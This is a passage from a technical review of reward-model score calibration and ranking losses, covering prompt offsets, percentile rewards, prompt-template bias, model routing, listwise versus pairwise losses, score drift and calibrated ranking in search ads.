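The weight b₁ applies to how far a response scores above the references, and b₂ applies to the level of the references. If the two weights are equal, b(x) cancels and we get the raw score on a new scale. If b₂ is zero, we get the centered score. Unlike Platt scaling on the score alone, this formula can change which responses a filter selects.

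Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the formula on half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested it on the other half. Selecting responses with the formula instead of raw scores changed their average rating by −0.011 to +0.018 points. They also tried a logistic version that predicts whether a rating is at least 2, and a correction predicted from the text of the prompt. The largest gain from any of these was 0.024, with a confidence interval from −0.022 to 0.051.

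So the raw scores already weighted the prompt level about as well as these formulas could. Each fit used only about 190 prompts, with one annotator's rating per response. More labels might allow a useful correction, but a developer with this much data has no good reason to expect one.

### Percentiles and win rates

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use percentiles to prepare rewards for reinforcement learning. They define the *calibrated reward* of a response as its chance of beating a response z from the reference model π_ref, with a tie counting as half a win:

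C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)), where z is drawn from π_ref(· | x)

In practice, they sample K responses to each training prompt and count how many the new response beats. If it beats 83 of 100 and ties with 4, its calibrated reward is 0.85. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated percentile of every possible response to a prompt is within

√(log(2/δ) / (2K))

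of its true value. For δ = 0.05, this is 0.14 with the 100 samples they used and 0.39 with twelve.

Percentiles don't change if we apply a strictly increasing function to a prompt's scores, so they remove offsets, differences in scale and every other distortion that preserves the order of responses to that prompt. They also remove any information about whether the responses are good overall. If ties are negligible, the percentile of a response from the reference model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. A filter that requires a percentile above 0.7 will therefore keep about 30 percent of the reference model's responses to every prompt, including prompts where every response is wrong.

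In the example above, the first response to F had a percentile of 1.0 and a human rating of 2, while the first response to E had a percentile of 0.8 and a rating of 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't test percentiles. Percentiles lose both the prompt level that made raw scores useful on HelpSteer and the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Balashankar and colleagues had good reason to accept this loss because they wanted a high *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beats one from the reference model. The win rate equals the average calibrated reward of the trained model's responses. It doesn't rise just because all the answers to a prompt are good.

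Percentiles also solve the scale problem in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Every prompt has the same distribution of percentiles under the reference model, so the penalty has the same effect everywhere. If the number of possible responses is large and ties are negligible, the optimal policy's win rate on every prompt is

win rate = 1 / (1 − e^(−1/β)) − β

For β = 0.1, the win rate according to the reward model itself is 90 percent, regardless of the model's original scale. People may disagree with the model's rankings.

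To test the method, Balashankar and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM-2 language model on two sets of Anthropic dialogues, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. At the same drift from the starting model, percentile rewards gave higher win rates than the competing methods on both sets of dialogues and about the same on summaries.

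They performed about as well as GRPO with less sampling during training. GRPO samples a new group of responses at each training step, while Balashankar and colleagues sampled and scored their reference responses once, before training.

A developer can also transform the percentiles to suit how the trained model will be used. If the developer plans to sample four responses and keep the best, a response near the top matters much more than one in the middle, so each percentile C is replaced with exp(10C). This raised the win rate of the best of four responses by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and up to 8 percent on summaries, compared with the best competing method.

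Balashankar and colleagues say that reward models are typically miscalibrated, meaning that responses' scores are not proportional to their ranks among responses to the same prompt. They found this by scoring 100 responses to each of ten prompts. Their sense of calibration differs from the scale calibration discussed earlier, because a reward model whose scores matched human ratings perfectly would still fail their test unless the ratings for every prompt were evenly spread.

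### Removing prompt-template bias

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for removing prompt-level scores before reinforcement learning. They start from the same free offset C(x), but suspect that the offset reward models learn doesn't depend only on the prompt. If all the training responses to requests for academic papers look like academic papers, the model may learn an offset for the combination of request and format. They call this *prompt-template bias*.

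The bias does no harm while every response has the requested format. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy may produce a response in a different format. If the reward model has learned to score academic papers higher in general than short briefs, it may score a paper above a brief even when the user asked for a brief. The policy then learns to write papers whatever the request.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a response written as a technology article at −3.01 and an actual advertisement at −3.15.

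Their solution adds a second output to the reward model, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score C(x) of its responses. They train both outputs together by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

η [(r(x, y⁺) − C(x))² + (r(x, y⁻) − C(x))²]

where η sets the weight of the term. During reinforcement learning they use r(x, y) − C(x) as the reward. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the technology article −5.76, so the better response came first.

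The subtraction can't have caused this change, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. The new order must come from the way the extra term changed training. If C(x) exactly equals the average of the two scores in a pair, the term becomes

(η/2) (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))²

which discourages large gaps between responses. If C(x) can't match that average, the term also pulls the scores towards a level that the model can predict from the prompt alone. This method is therefore only partly an adjustment after training.

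The subtraction has a smaller role, as a baseline that can reduce noise in training. Wang and colleagues report that the whole method improves the quality of generated responses, and that adding a correction for length bias improves quality further.

These results don't conflict with the losses on HelpSteer. In reinforcement learning, the policy only chooses a response to the user's prompt, so it can't use the fact that one prompt tends to get better answers than another. A filter chooses between prompts, so it can use that information. Wang and colleagues also assume that different kinds of prompts should have similar average rewards once the bias is gone. That assumption is harmless in their setting, but in a filter it would remove the differences that made raw scores useful.

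### Predicting average rewards and choosing a language model

A prompt's average score can also be useful before a response is generated. Hasanaliyev and colleagues trained a linear predictor for each language model on half of their 4,000 prompts and tested it on the other half. The input was an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers. The table shows the share of variance the predictions explained. Each range covers the five language models.

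| Reward model | All prompts | Code | Mathematics | Instruction following | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A value of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they were worse. Predictions were much less accurate for mathematics and instruction following than for code and chat. For InternLM, part of the predictions' success on the full set must come from distinguishing between kinds of prompts.

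Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the averages less predictable on HelpSteer2, where a similar method explained 7 to 31 percent of the variance for their six reward models. Their averages came from only two responses per prompt, compared with 32 for Hasanaliyev and colleagues, so they contained more noise that no method could predict.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for *routing*, which means choosing a language model for each prompt before generating an answer. Their router picks the model i with the highest value of

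predicted average reward of model i − λ × cost of model i

where λ sets how much the developer cares about cost. They took a model's cost to be proportional to its number of parameters.

Suppose a developer can choose between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and λ is 0.005 per billion parameters. The penalties subtracted from their predicted rewards are then 0.04 and 0.35. On prompt G, the predicted rewards are 2.0 and 2.6, so the larger model has the higher adjusted score, 2.25 compared with 1.96. On prompt H, they are 7.1 and 7.2, so the smaller model has the higher adjusted score, 7.06 compared with 6.85.

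Adding 10 to both predictions for H would not change the router's choice, because the router compares language models on the same prompt. Routing therefore works even if the prompt offsets are arbitrary, provided that the predictors learn them equally well for each language model. The scale of the scores does affect routing, because multiplying H's scores by ten would widen the gap between the two models from 0.1 to 1.0, and the router would then choose the larger model.

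This method needs only one reward predictor for each language model. An alternative is to train a classifier for each pair of models to predict which will give the better response. In a comparison using five language models, the five predictors were about as accurate as the ten classifiers needed to cover every pair. To add another language model, a developer only has to sample its responses, score them and train one more predictor.

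For all three reward models, the router gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than using a single language model for every prompt or choosing one at random. It also matched Zooter, an earlier router that trains one network to predict which language model will score highest. A stronger baseline was given the category of each test prompt and used the language model with the best cost-adjusted average in that category. The router, which was not given the categories, beat this baseline with two of the reward models and came close with GRM-2B.

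These comparisons measured success with the same reward models that trained the router, so they can't show whether people would prefer its choices. Hasanaliyev and colleagues therefore ran another test on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The router outperformed Zooter and nearly matched the baseline that was given each question's category.

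## Choosing a pointwise, pairwise or listwise loss

Adjusting finished scores can only reuse information they already contain. That information depends largely on the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Search researchers sort losses into three kinds. A pointwise loss compares each item's score with its label, a pairwise loss evaluates the order of two items, and a listwise loss evaluates all the candidates for a query together. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents all three as options for training reward models.

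### Seven losses on one list

Suppose a prompt has several responses with scores sᵢ and labels yᵢ between 0 and 1, where a higher label means a better response. One common pointwise loss is

squared error = Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²

Another is logistic loss, which is the log loss from earlier with σ(sᵢ) as the prediction, added up over the responses instead of averaged.

Pointwise squared error and logistic loss both tie the score to the average label. If ten people judge a response and seven call it good, squared error is smallest at a score of 0.7, and logistic loss is smallest at about 0.85, because σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7.

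RankNet, the standard pairwise loss, adds up one term for every pair in which response i has a higher label than response j:

RankNet = Σ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If there are only two responses and the labels record which one a person preferred, the RankNet loss has a single term, log(1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻))), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. This equals −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the scores are the policy's implicit rewards, RankNet on two responses is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss.

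The softmax loss, which search researchers know from a method called ListNet, turns both the labels and the scores into shares that add up to 1:

softmax loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ = yᵢ / Σ yⱼ and pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The Plackett-Luce model describes a person who builds a ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to exp(s). The probability of ranking three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 is

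P = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

and the loss is −log P, also called ListMLE. With two responses it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss again.

Two other losses aim at NDCG, the search measure that gives more credit near the top of the list. NDCG depends on whole-number positions, which jump when two scores cross, so training can't improve it by small steps. ApproxNDCG replaces each position with a smooth estimate:

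rᵢ = 1 + Σ σ(β(sⱼ − sᵢ)), summed over the other responses j

ApproxNDCG = −(1 / ideal DCG) Σ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(1 + rᵢ)

A larger β brings the estimate closer to the true position. LambdaLoss, a later form of LambdaRank, keeps the RankNet terms but multiplies each by the change in DCG that would result from swapping the two responses:

Δᵢⱼ = |2^yᵢ − 2^yⱼ| × |1/log₂(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log₂(1 + τⱼ)|

where τᵢ is the current position of response i.

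The table shows which scores each loss favors for three responses with labels 1, 0.5 and 0. It gives the loss for four sets of scores, with β = 1, and lower values are better.

| Loss | 1, 0.5, 0 (equal to labels) | 11, 10.5, 10 (plus 10) | 0.5, 1, 0 (top two swapped) | 4, 2, 0 (times 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 300 | 0.50 | 11.25 |
| Logistic | 1.73 | 15.25 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| RankNet | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.76 | 0.27 |
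| Softmax | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| ApproxNDCG | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.73 | −0.93 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Squared error is much lower for the swapped scores than for the stretched ones, although only the stretched scores have the right order. A pointwise loss can therefore sacrifice ranking for accurate values. The RankNet and Plackett-Luce losses fall steeply when the gaps between scores widen, and would keep falling if the gaps widened further. The softmax loss, by contrast, is lowest when the top two responses have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, between their scores.

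LambdaLoss differs from RankNet in how much weight it gives each ranking mistake. With the first set of scores, the weight is 0.50 for misordering the best and worst responses, 0.22 for the best and middle, and 0.05 for the middle and worst.

### Why these losses can't calibrate scores

Adding 10 to every score changes the two pointwise losses and none of the others. Yan and colleagues call a loss *translation-invariant* if

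ℓ(y, s + w) = ℓ(y, s)

for any constant w added to all the scores in a list. RankNet, softmax, Plackett-Luce and ApproxNDCG have this property because their formulas depend only on differences between scores. LambdaLoss also uses positions, which a shared constant doesn't change.

Yan and colleagues prove that a loss can't be scale calibrated if adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. If it were, some one-to-one function f would convert the scores that minimize the loss into expected labels, so f(sᵢ) = E[yᵢ] for every item. The shifted scores sᵢ + w also minimize the loss, so f(sᵢ + w) = E[yᵢ] as well. Because f is one-to-one, w must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that the loss allows other shifts.

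The proof requires the same f to work for every set of minimizing scores. Training adds up the losses of separate queries, so each query can have its own constant added to its scores. If all queries shared one constant, we could meet the requirement by subtracting it before applying f. When the constants differ, there may be no single increasing function that turns the scores into labels, as with prompts A and B earlier.

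A model trained with such a loss may still have well-calibrated scores, but the loss would be just as low if they were badly calibrated. The useful prompt averages on HelpSteer suggest that a network may learn sensible score levels for other reasons.

### Scores that drift during training

Translation invariance can also make training unstable. Yan and colleagues trained neural rankers on Istella, a public search dataset, and plotted the average score over 100,000 training steps. The averages moved steadily away from zero, reaching magnitudes on the order of 10 with RankNet, 1,000 with softmax and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG. Adding a calibration term to the softmax loss kept the average near zero.

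Their explanation starts with training that uses all the data at every step. Near the minimum, each step changes the scores less and less, so the scores settle. In practice, each step uses a small batch of queries, and only the combined effect of a full pass through the data has to leave the loss unchanged. Moving all the scores by the same amount satisfies this condition. Because a neural network is nonlinear, the updates from different batches generally don't cancel exactly, and the remainder can shift every score in the same direction. The loss doesn't penalize this shift, so it can continue on every pass.

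Yan and colleagues' argument shows that the scores can drift and gives a reason to expect it, but it doesn't prove their proposition that the scores must diverge, because the pushes on the scores could happen to cancel in some networks. The training curves are better evidence that drift occurs in practice.

Rounding can erase small differences between large scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, representable numbers near 900 are 4 apart, so scores of 900 and 900.3 both become 900. Platt scaling can't restore the lost difference. In Google's advertising system, a ranker trained with a softmax loss alone for five months ranked worse than one trained with a pointwise loss.

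Penalizing large network weights slows the drift, but Yan and colleagues found that it didn't calibrate the scores and could make ranking worse.

Drift is a different problem from prompt offsets. A shift shared by all queries doesn't change which documents in a pool score highest, as long as rounding doesn't erase the differences. The training curves show only an overall average, so we can't tell from them whether scores for different queries also drift apart. Developers usually train a reward model once on a fixed set of preferences, so drift has less time to build up than in an advertising system that trains continually.

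### Longer lists don't fix the offset

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for developers, recommends listwise reward models partly because, in contrast to pairwise ones, "listwise models learn absolute reward scale." The loss it recommends is Plackett-Luce, so we can check the claim by adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt. At each step of the ranking, the probability of picking response i becomes

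exp(rᵢ + c(x)) / Σ exp(rⱼ + c(x)) = exp(c(x)) exp(rᵢ) / [exp(c(x)) Σ exp(rⱼ)] = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

The constant cancels, so the claim is wrong. The handbook also describes ListNet, where the constant cancels in the same way.

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues use this to extend DPO from pairs to full rankings, since the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in both cases. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the parameters of the reward function to sum to zero so that the data can identify them. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter, this sets the average reward to zero by convention, regardless of how good the responses are.

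A longer list gives more information about differences between scores. Two responses have one gap between their scores, while nine have eight independent gaps. In both cases, the gaps leave one number per prompt undetermined, the constant that could be added to all of its scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes the more careful claim that Plackett-Luce captures relative margins across the whole list.

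A single ranking doesn't determine even the gaps between scores. Fitting Plackett-Luce to only one ranking would push the scores apart without limit, as the last column of the table suggests. The gaps stay finite only if there is some disagreement, either between people who rank the same responses or between rankings of similar responses to other prompts.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses Plackett-Luce to learn how strong preferences are. It ranks comparisons rather than individual responses, scoring each comparison by the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. The ranking also includes a virtual item with a fixed score of zero. This anchors the differences, but the rewards themselves can still move up or down together. Anchoring the rewards would require ranking the fixed item directly against the responses, as one of Yan and colleagues' calibrated losses does with a virtual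 document.

The handbook also presents listwise reward models as a natural fit for GRPO. But GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so it would discard an absolute level even if the reward model had learned one.

### Why listwise losses help in search

Search researchers have good evidence, including the earlier results on Istella and on Alibaba's advertising data, that listwise losses rank better than pointwise ones. Liu and colleagues say search researchers have also found that listwise training can beat pairwise training. The Istella and Alibaba results don't test listwise losses against pairwise ones, and neither do Yan and colleagues' experiments, which compare softmax only with pointwise losses.

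Listwise losses can help when lists are long. Istella, for example, has an average of 316 documents per query, and 96 percent of all its documents are irrelevant. If the labels differ by the same amount, swapping the documents in positions 1 and 2 changes DCG more than 1,000 times as much as swapping those in positions 100 and 101. RankNet gives the two mistakes equal weight, whereas LambdaLoss gives more weight to the mistake at the top of the list, which users will notice.

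Reward models are usually trained on much shorter lists than search rankers. With eight responses, swapping the top two matters only about 20 times as much as swapping the bottom two. So there is less to gain from weighting the top positions more heavily, even if everything else about search carries over.

### Rankings or pairs

Early reward models were trained on ranked lists split into pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, people ranked K responses to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 pairs for nine responses, and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

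A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but they are not independent judgments. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows, yet a pairwise loss counts it as new evidence. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood both find the right rewards with enough data, provided that people rank according to Plackett-Luce and the reward is a linear function of known features. Given the same large number of rankings, the full likelihood has a smaller error.

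Zhu and colleagues compared the full likelihood with a pairwise loss in a simulation with three random features per response and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. The full likelihood was more accurate, and its advantage was larger with nine responses. The simulation used no language model or human rankings, and its rankings followed Plackett-Luce exactly. The guarantees for limited data look better for pairs, because the error bound for the full likelihood grows with K, the number of responses in each ranking. Zhu and colleagues think it grows because their proof is loose. They also cite advice not to ask people to compare more than seven options, so lists can't grow much longer without an AI judge.

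Later results are mixed. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett-Luce model. But in their experiments, splitting the same rankings into pairs gave better results with less computation.

The same paper reports a finding by Xu and Kankanhalli that favors listwise training. The pairwise Bradley-Terry model and the listwise Plackett-Luce model both become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, but Plackett-Luce less so. Suppose people prefer A to B and C to B, each 99 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A and C are equally good. If the preference for A over B rises to 99.9 percent, it predicts that people prefer A to C 91 percent of the time. Annotators would have to label thousands of pairs to tell 99 from 99.9 percent reliably.

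### Training policies on ranked lists

In the largest comparison of search losses on language models, Liu and colleagues trained policies rather than reward models. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. They then used an 11-billion-parameter model to compare every pair of responses, and labeled each response with its average probability of winning. Finally, they trained the smaller model with seven losses, using its implicit rewards as scores. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

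LambdaLoss gave the best results. Plackett-Luce did no better than pairwise training on all the pairs, and softmax was not competitive. So part of the advantage that listwise losses have in search carried over, but only for LambdaLoss. All the methods benefited from more than two responses per prompt, and LambdaLoss kept improving as the lists grew.

Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the label values. RankNet and Plackett-Luce treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, because both lists have the same order. LambdaLoss gives the best-worst pair about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second, so differences that may be noise have less effect on training.

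These labels don't measure the overall quality of the list. If the two directions of each comparison add up to 1, the average label is 0.5 for every prompt, whether the responses are excellent or terrible. So even the models trained with pointwise losses in this experiment could not learn which prompts had better responses.

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on two larger models. They trained each model for three rounds on its own responses, then measured its win rate on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The contrastive loss is a softmax loss with one preferred response and several rejected ones.

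| Objective | Gemma 2, 2B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| Pairwise (DPO) | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| Plackett-Luce (ListMLE) | 49.8 | 38.0 |
| "LambdaRank" | 43.8 | 40.3 |

Every objective that used more than one pair beat pairwise training, but the best one varied with the model being trained and the reward model that ranked the responses. When Jin and colleagues trained another version of Mistral, their LambdaRank objective scored 34.9 against 31.6 for the contrastive objective with one reward model, but 35.8 against 41.5 with a stronger one.

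The name "LambdaRank" is misleading here because the formula Jin and colleagues give does not weight the pairs. It is plain RankNet, summed over every pair in the list. Its advantage over DPO is therefore evidence for using more comparisons per prompt, as InstructGPT did, and not for a listwise loss.

### Training rankers and reward models

*Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests small rankers that choose the best of ten responses. The rankers have fewer than 500,000 parameters and take as input the internal features of the language model that wrote the responses. The listwise ranker processes all ten responses together and trains with a softmax loss, while the pointwise ranker scores each response separately and trains with a logistic loss. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the listwise result first.

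| Language model | Mathematics | Code | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 / 45.8 | 54.5 / 55.1 | 32.6 / 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.8 / 75.2 | 63.2 / 62.7 | 71.0 / 70.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.1 / 81.3 | 74.2 / 74.6 | 72.8 / 72.4 |

The listwise ranker won five of the nine comparisons, and its average lead over all nine was 0.3 points. Its largest lead, 2.2 points, amounts to 11 of 500 test problems. Listwise losses have a clear advantage over pointwise losses in search, but they did not in these comparisons, even though the listwise ranker could also compare the responses directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a pairwise ranker.

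One explanation is that the labels here are either right or wrong, so the ranker only has to put some correct response first. The two methods also learn from different prompts. Before training the listwise ranker, Zhang and colleagues removed every list whose responses were all correct or all wrong. A pointwise loss can learn from these lists, which provide direct evidence about which prompts have good responses.

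Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favor of listwise losses in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with each of five losses to produce reward models that score explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. Each example has five explanations, from a good one written by a person down to nonsense such as "Penguin migration patterns suggest umbrella distribution." Separation is the spread of the predicted scores divided by the spread of the labels.

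| Loss | NDCG of the top five | Rank correlation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.815 | 0.547 | 0.124 |
| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.523 |
| ListNet | 0.996 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

Bailleux and colleagues then used three of the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). With ListNet, training converged in 1,000 steps and 9 percent of the resulting explanations contained errors. With Bradley-Terry, it took 3,200 steps and 18 percent contained errors. With squared error, training never converged, which they attribute to scores so close together that noise obscured the differences.

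These gaps are much larger than in the other experiments, probably because of the data. Only the best of the five explanations was written by a person. The other four came from templates, and their order was fixed in advance, so a model could do well by learning to recognize the templates. Several larger models trained with ListNet ranked every test example perfectly, which almost never happens with human preferences.

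The loss formulas don't explain some of the other differences in the table. RankNet is the Bradley-Terry loss on all the pairs in a list, so the RankNet and Bradley-Terry rows must differ in their pairs, labels or training details. Squared error is lowest when each score equals the expected label. If the network can distinguish the five levels, as it did with ListNet, the narrow range of scores under squared error suggests a problem with training rather than with the loss itself.

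Bailleux and colleagues found that listwise losses work best when the quality levels are clearly separated, and that pairwise losses work better with noisy human annotations. Most preference data for reward models are noisy in this way.

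## Training search rankers whose scores are also calibrated

Pointwise losses calibrate scores, but ranking losses often order documents better, so search researchers looked for ways to combine the two in one model, which they call *calibrated ranking*.

### Adding a pointwise loss to a ranking loss

Sculley proposed the simplest method in 2010 and called it combined regression and ranking. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

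L = (1 − α) L_point + α L_rank

L_point is a pointwise loss, L_rank is a pairwise or listwise one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on ranking. *Click-through Prediction for Advertising in Twitter Timeline* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2015) explains that Sculley's algorithm calculates only one of the two losses at each step. It draws a pair of documents with probability α and a single document otherwise, so over many steps the updates average out to those of the weighted sum of the two losses.

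For each query, the labels in L_point alone determine which overall level of scores minimizes the sum. This works for clicks because a click means the same thing whatever the query.

Twitter had another reason to combine the losses. Most of its auctions chose at most one ad, so most ads that users saw had no other ad to be paired with. A pairwise loss alone would discard those records, along with every query that got no clicks.

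In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) separate the two goals by training a model with a ranking loss alone and then fitting isotonic regression to its scores. They prove that if a model ranks as well as possible and is also calibrated, its outputs are the true probabilities. But the proof applies to ranking over the whole dataset. If the training loss only compares documents for the same query, the ranker may misorder documents from different queries, and isotonic regression cannot reverse that order.

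Adding a ranking loss can also make the predicted probabilities more accurate. Sculley found this in some tests with rare events, and *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) reports a similar result for advertising. A model trained with logistic loss alone predicted far too few clicks for the ads it rated lowest and far too many for those it rated highest. Adding a pairwise loss made both errors much smaller without later calibration. It also avoided the drift that ranking losses can cause when used alone.

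### Two outputs or a virtual document

Yan and colleagues tested the weighted sum with softmax as the ranking loss, along with two other designs.

One design gives the neural network two outputs that share the same hidden layers. The pointwise loss trains one output and the ranking loss trains the other. After training, the search engine uses only the pointwise output. The ranking loss can improve this output because it also trains the shared layers.

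The other design adds a virtual document to every query's list, with a fixed score of 0 and a fixed label y₀. The softmax loss then becomes

L = −Σ yᵢsᵢ + (y₀ + Σ yᵢ) log(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where the sums run over the real documents and the 1 is exp(0), from the virtual document. The real scores can no longer all move together for free, because the virtual document stays where it is.

To find the best scores, we set the derivative of the loss with respect to each sᵢ to zero. This gives

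exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ)) = yᵢ / (y₀ + Σ yⱼ)

so each document's share under the softmax equals its share of the labels. The shares on each side add up to 1 once we include the virtual document, so its two shares must also be equal:

1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ)) = y₀ / (y₀ + Σ yⱼ)

Dividing the first equation by the second leaves exp(sᵢ) = yᵢ / y₀, or

yᵢ = y₀ exp(sᵢ)

If the labels vary at random, as clicks do, the same formula gives the expected label. Since y₀ is the same for every query, this curve is too, so the scores are scale calibrated.

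For example, if y₀ is 0.01, two documents with click probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 should score log 20 = 3.00 and log 10 = 2.30. If the best document for another query has a click probability of 0.02, it should score log 2 = 0.69.

The virtual document also lets the model learn from queries without relevant results. If every real label is zero, the ordinary softmax loss is zero whatever the scores. With the virtual document, the loss is y₀ log(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ)). Minimizing it pushes all the scores down, though only weakly when y₀ is small.

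With RankNet instead of softmax, the virtual document adds a comparison between each real document's score and 0. If the real labels are 0 or 1 and y₀ lies between them, these comparisons add up to the logistic loss. The total is then RankNet plus a pointwise loss, which is Sculley's idea.

### Results on public data and Google ads

Yan and colleagues tested all three methods on two public search datasets, Istella and Web30K, which has an average of 119 documents per query. The first table shows results with labels reduced to relevant or irrelevant. Calibration error is the within-query version described earlier. "Stable" means that a model's average score had stopped drifting by the end of training.

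| Method | Web30K NDCG | Web30K log loss | Web30K calibration error | Istella NDCG | Istella log loss | Istella calibration error | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.457 | 0.586 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.0600 | 0.0175 | yes |
| Softmax | 0.500 | 2.665 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 2.5206 | 0.5962 | no |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.0651 | 0.0241 | no |
| Weighted sum | 0.497 | 0.601 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.0618 | 0.0207 | yes |
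| Two outputs | 0.495 | 0.602 | 0.127 | 0.662 | 0.0638 | 0.0228 | yes |
| Virtual document | 0.501 | 0.627 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.0645 | 0.0229 | yes |

The virtual document kept all of softmax's ranking advantage, while the weighted sum gave up some of it for better calibration. The model with two outputs ranked much worse than softmax on Istella, so sharing hidden layers gave it less than half of the ranking improvement.

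After Platt scaling, the ranker trained with softmax loss was better calibrated than the one trained with the virtual document on Web30K, though slightly worse calibrated on Istella. If a model is trained once on a fixed dataset, these results give only a weak reason to change the loss.

The second table shows the same methods when the goal is to predict the original relevance grades, from 0 to 4. The pointwise loss is now squared error.

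| Method | Web30K NDCG | Web30K squared error | Web30K calibration error | Istella NDCG | Istella squared error | Istella calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.496 | 0.546 | 0.188 | 0.679 | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| Softmax | 0.500 | 67,300 | 123 | 0.698 | 16,800,000 | 955 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.208 | 0.698 | 0.137 | 0.062 |
| Weighted sum | 0.498 | 0.571 | 0.200 | 0.684 | 0.278 | 0.197 |
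| Two outputs | 0.501 | 0.541 | 0.184 | 0.691 | 0.149 | 0.103 |
| Virtual document | 0.501 | 0.559 | 0.225 | 0.699 | 0.135 | 0.061 |

On Web30K, the model with two outputs beat the pointwise model at both ranking and predicting grades. On Istella, the weighted sum had more than twice the squared error of the pointwise model.

The strongest evidence for changing the loss comes from Google's search ads. Yan and colleagues changed only the deployed model's loss and trained it continuously on five months of data. Compared with logistic loss, softmax alone lowered the average AUC within queries by 1.8 percent and the average predicted click rate by 99.6 percent. Platt scaling corrected the average predicted click rate but couldn't fix the ranking. The weighted sum of the two losses left the average predicted click rate unchanged and raised AUC by 0.9 percent. In this system, a gain of 0.5 percent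 has a very significant effect on the business.

Google deployed the weighted sum. Yan and colleagues lacked the resources to test the other two methods on ads. They also report only the average predicted click rate, not how accurate the predictions were for individual ads.

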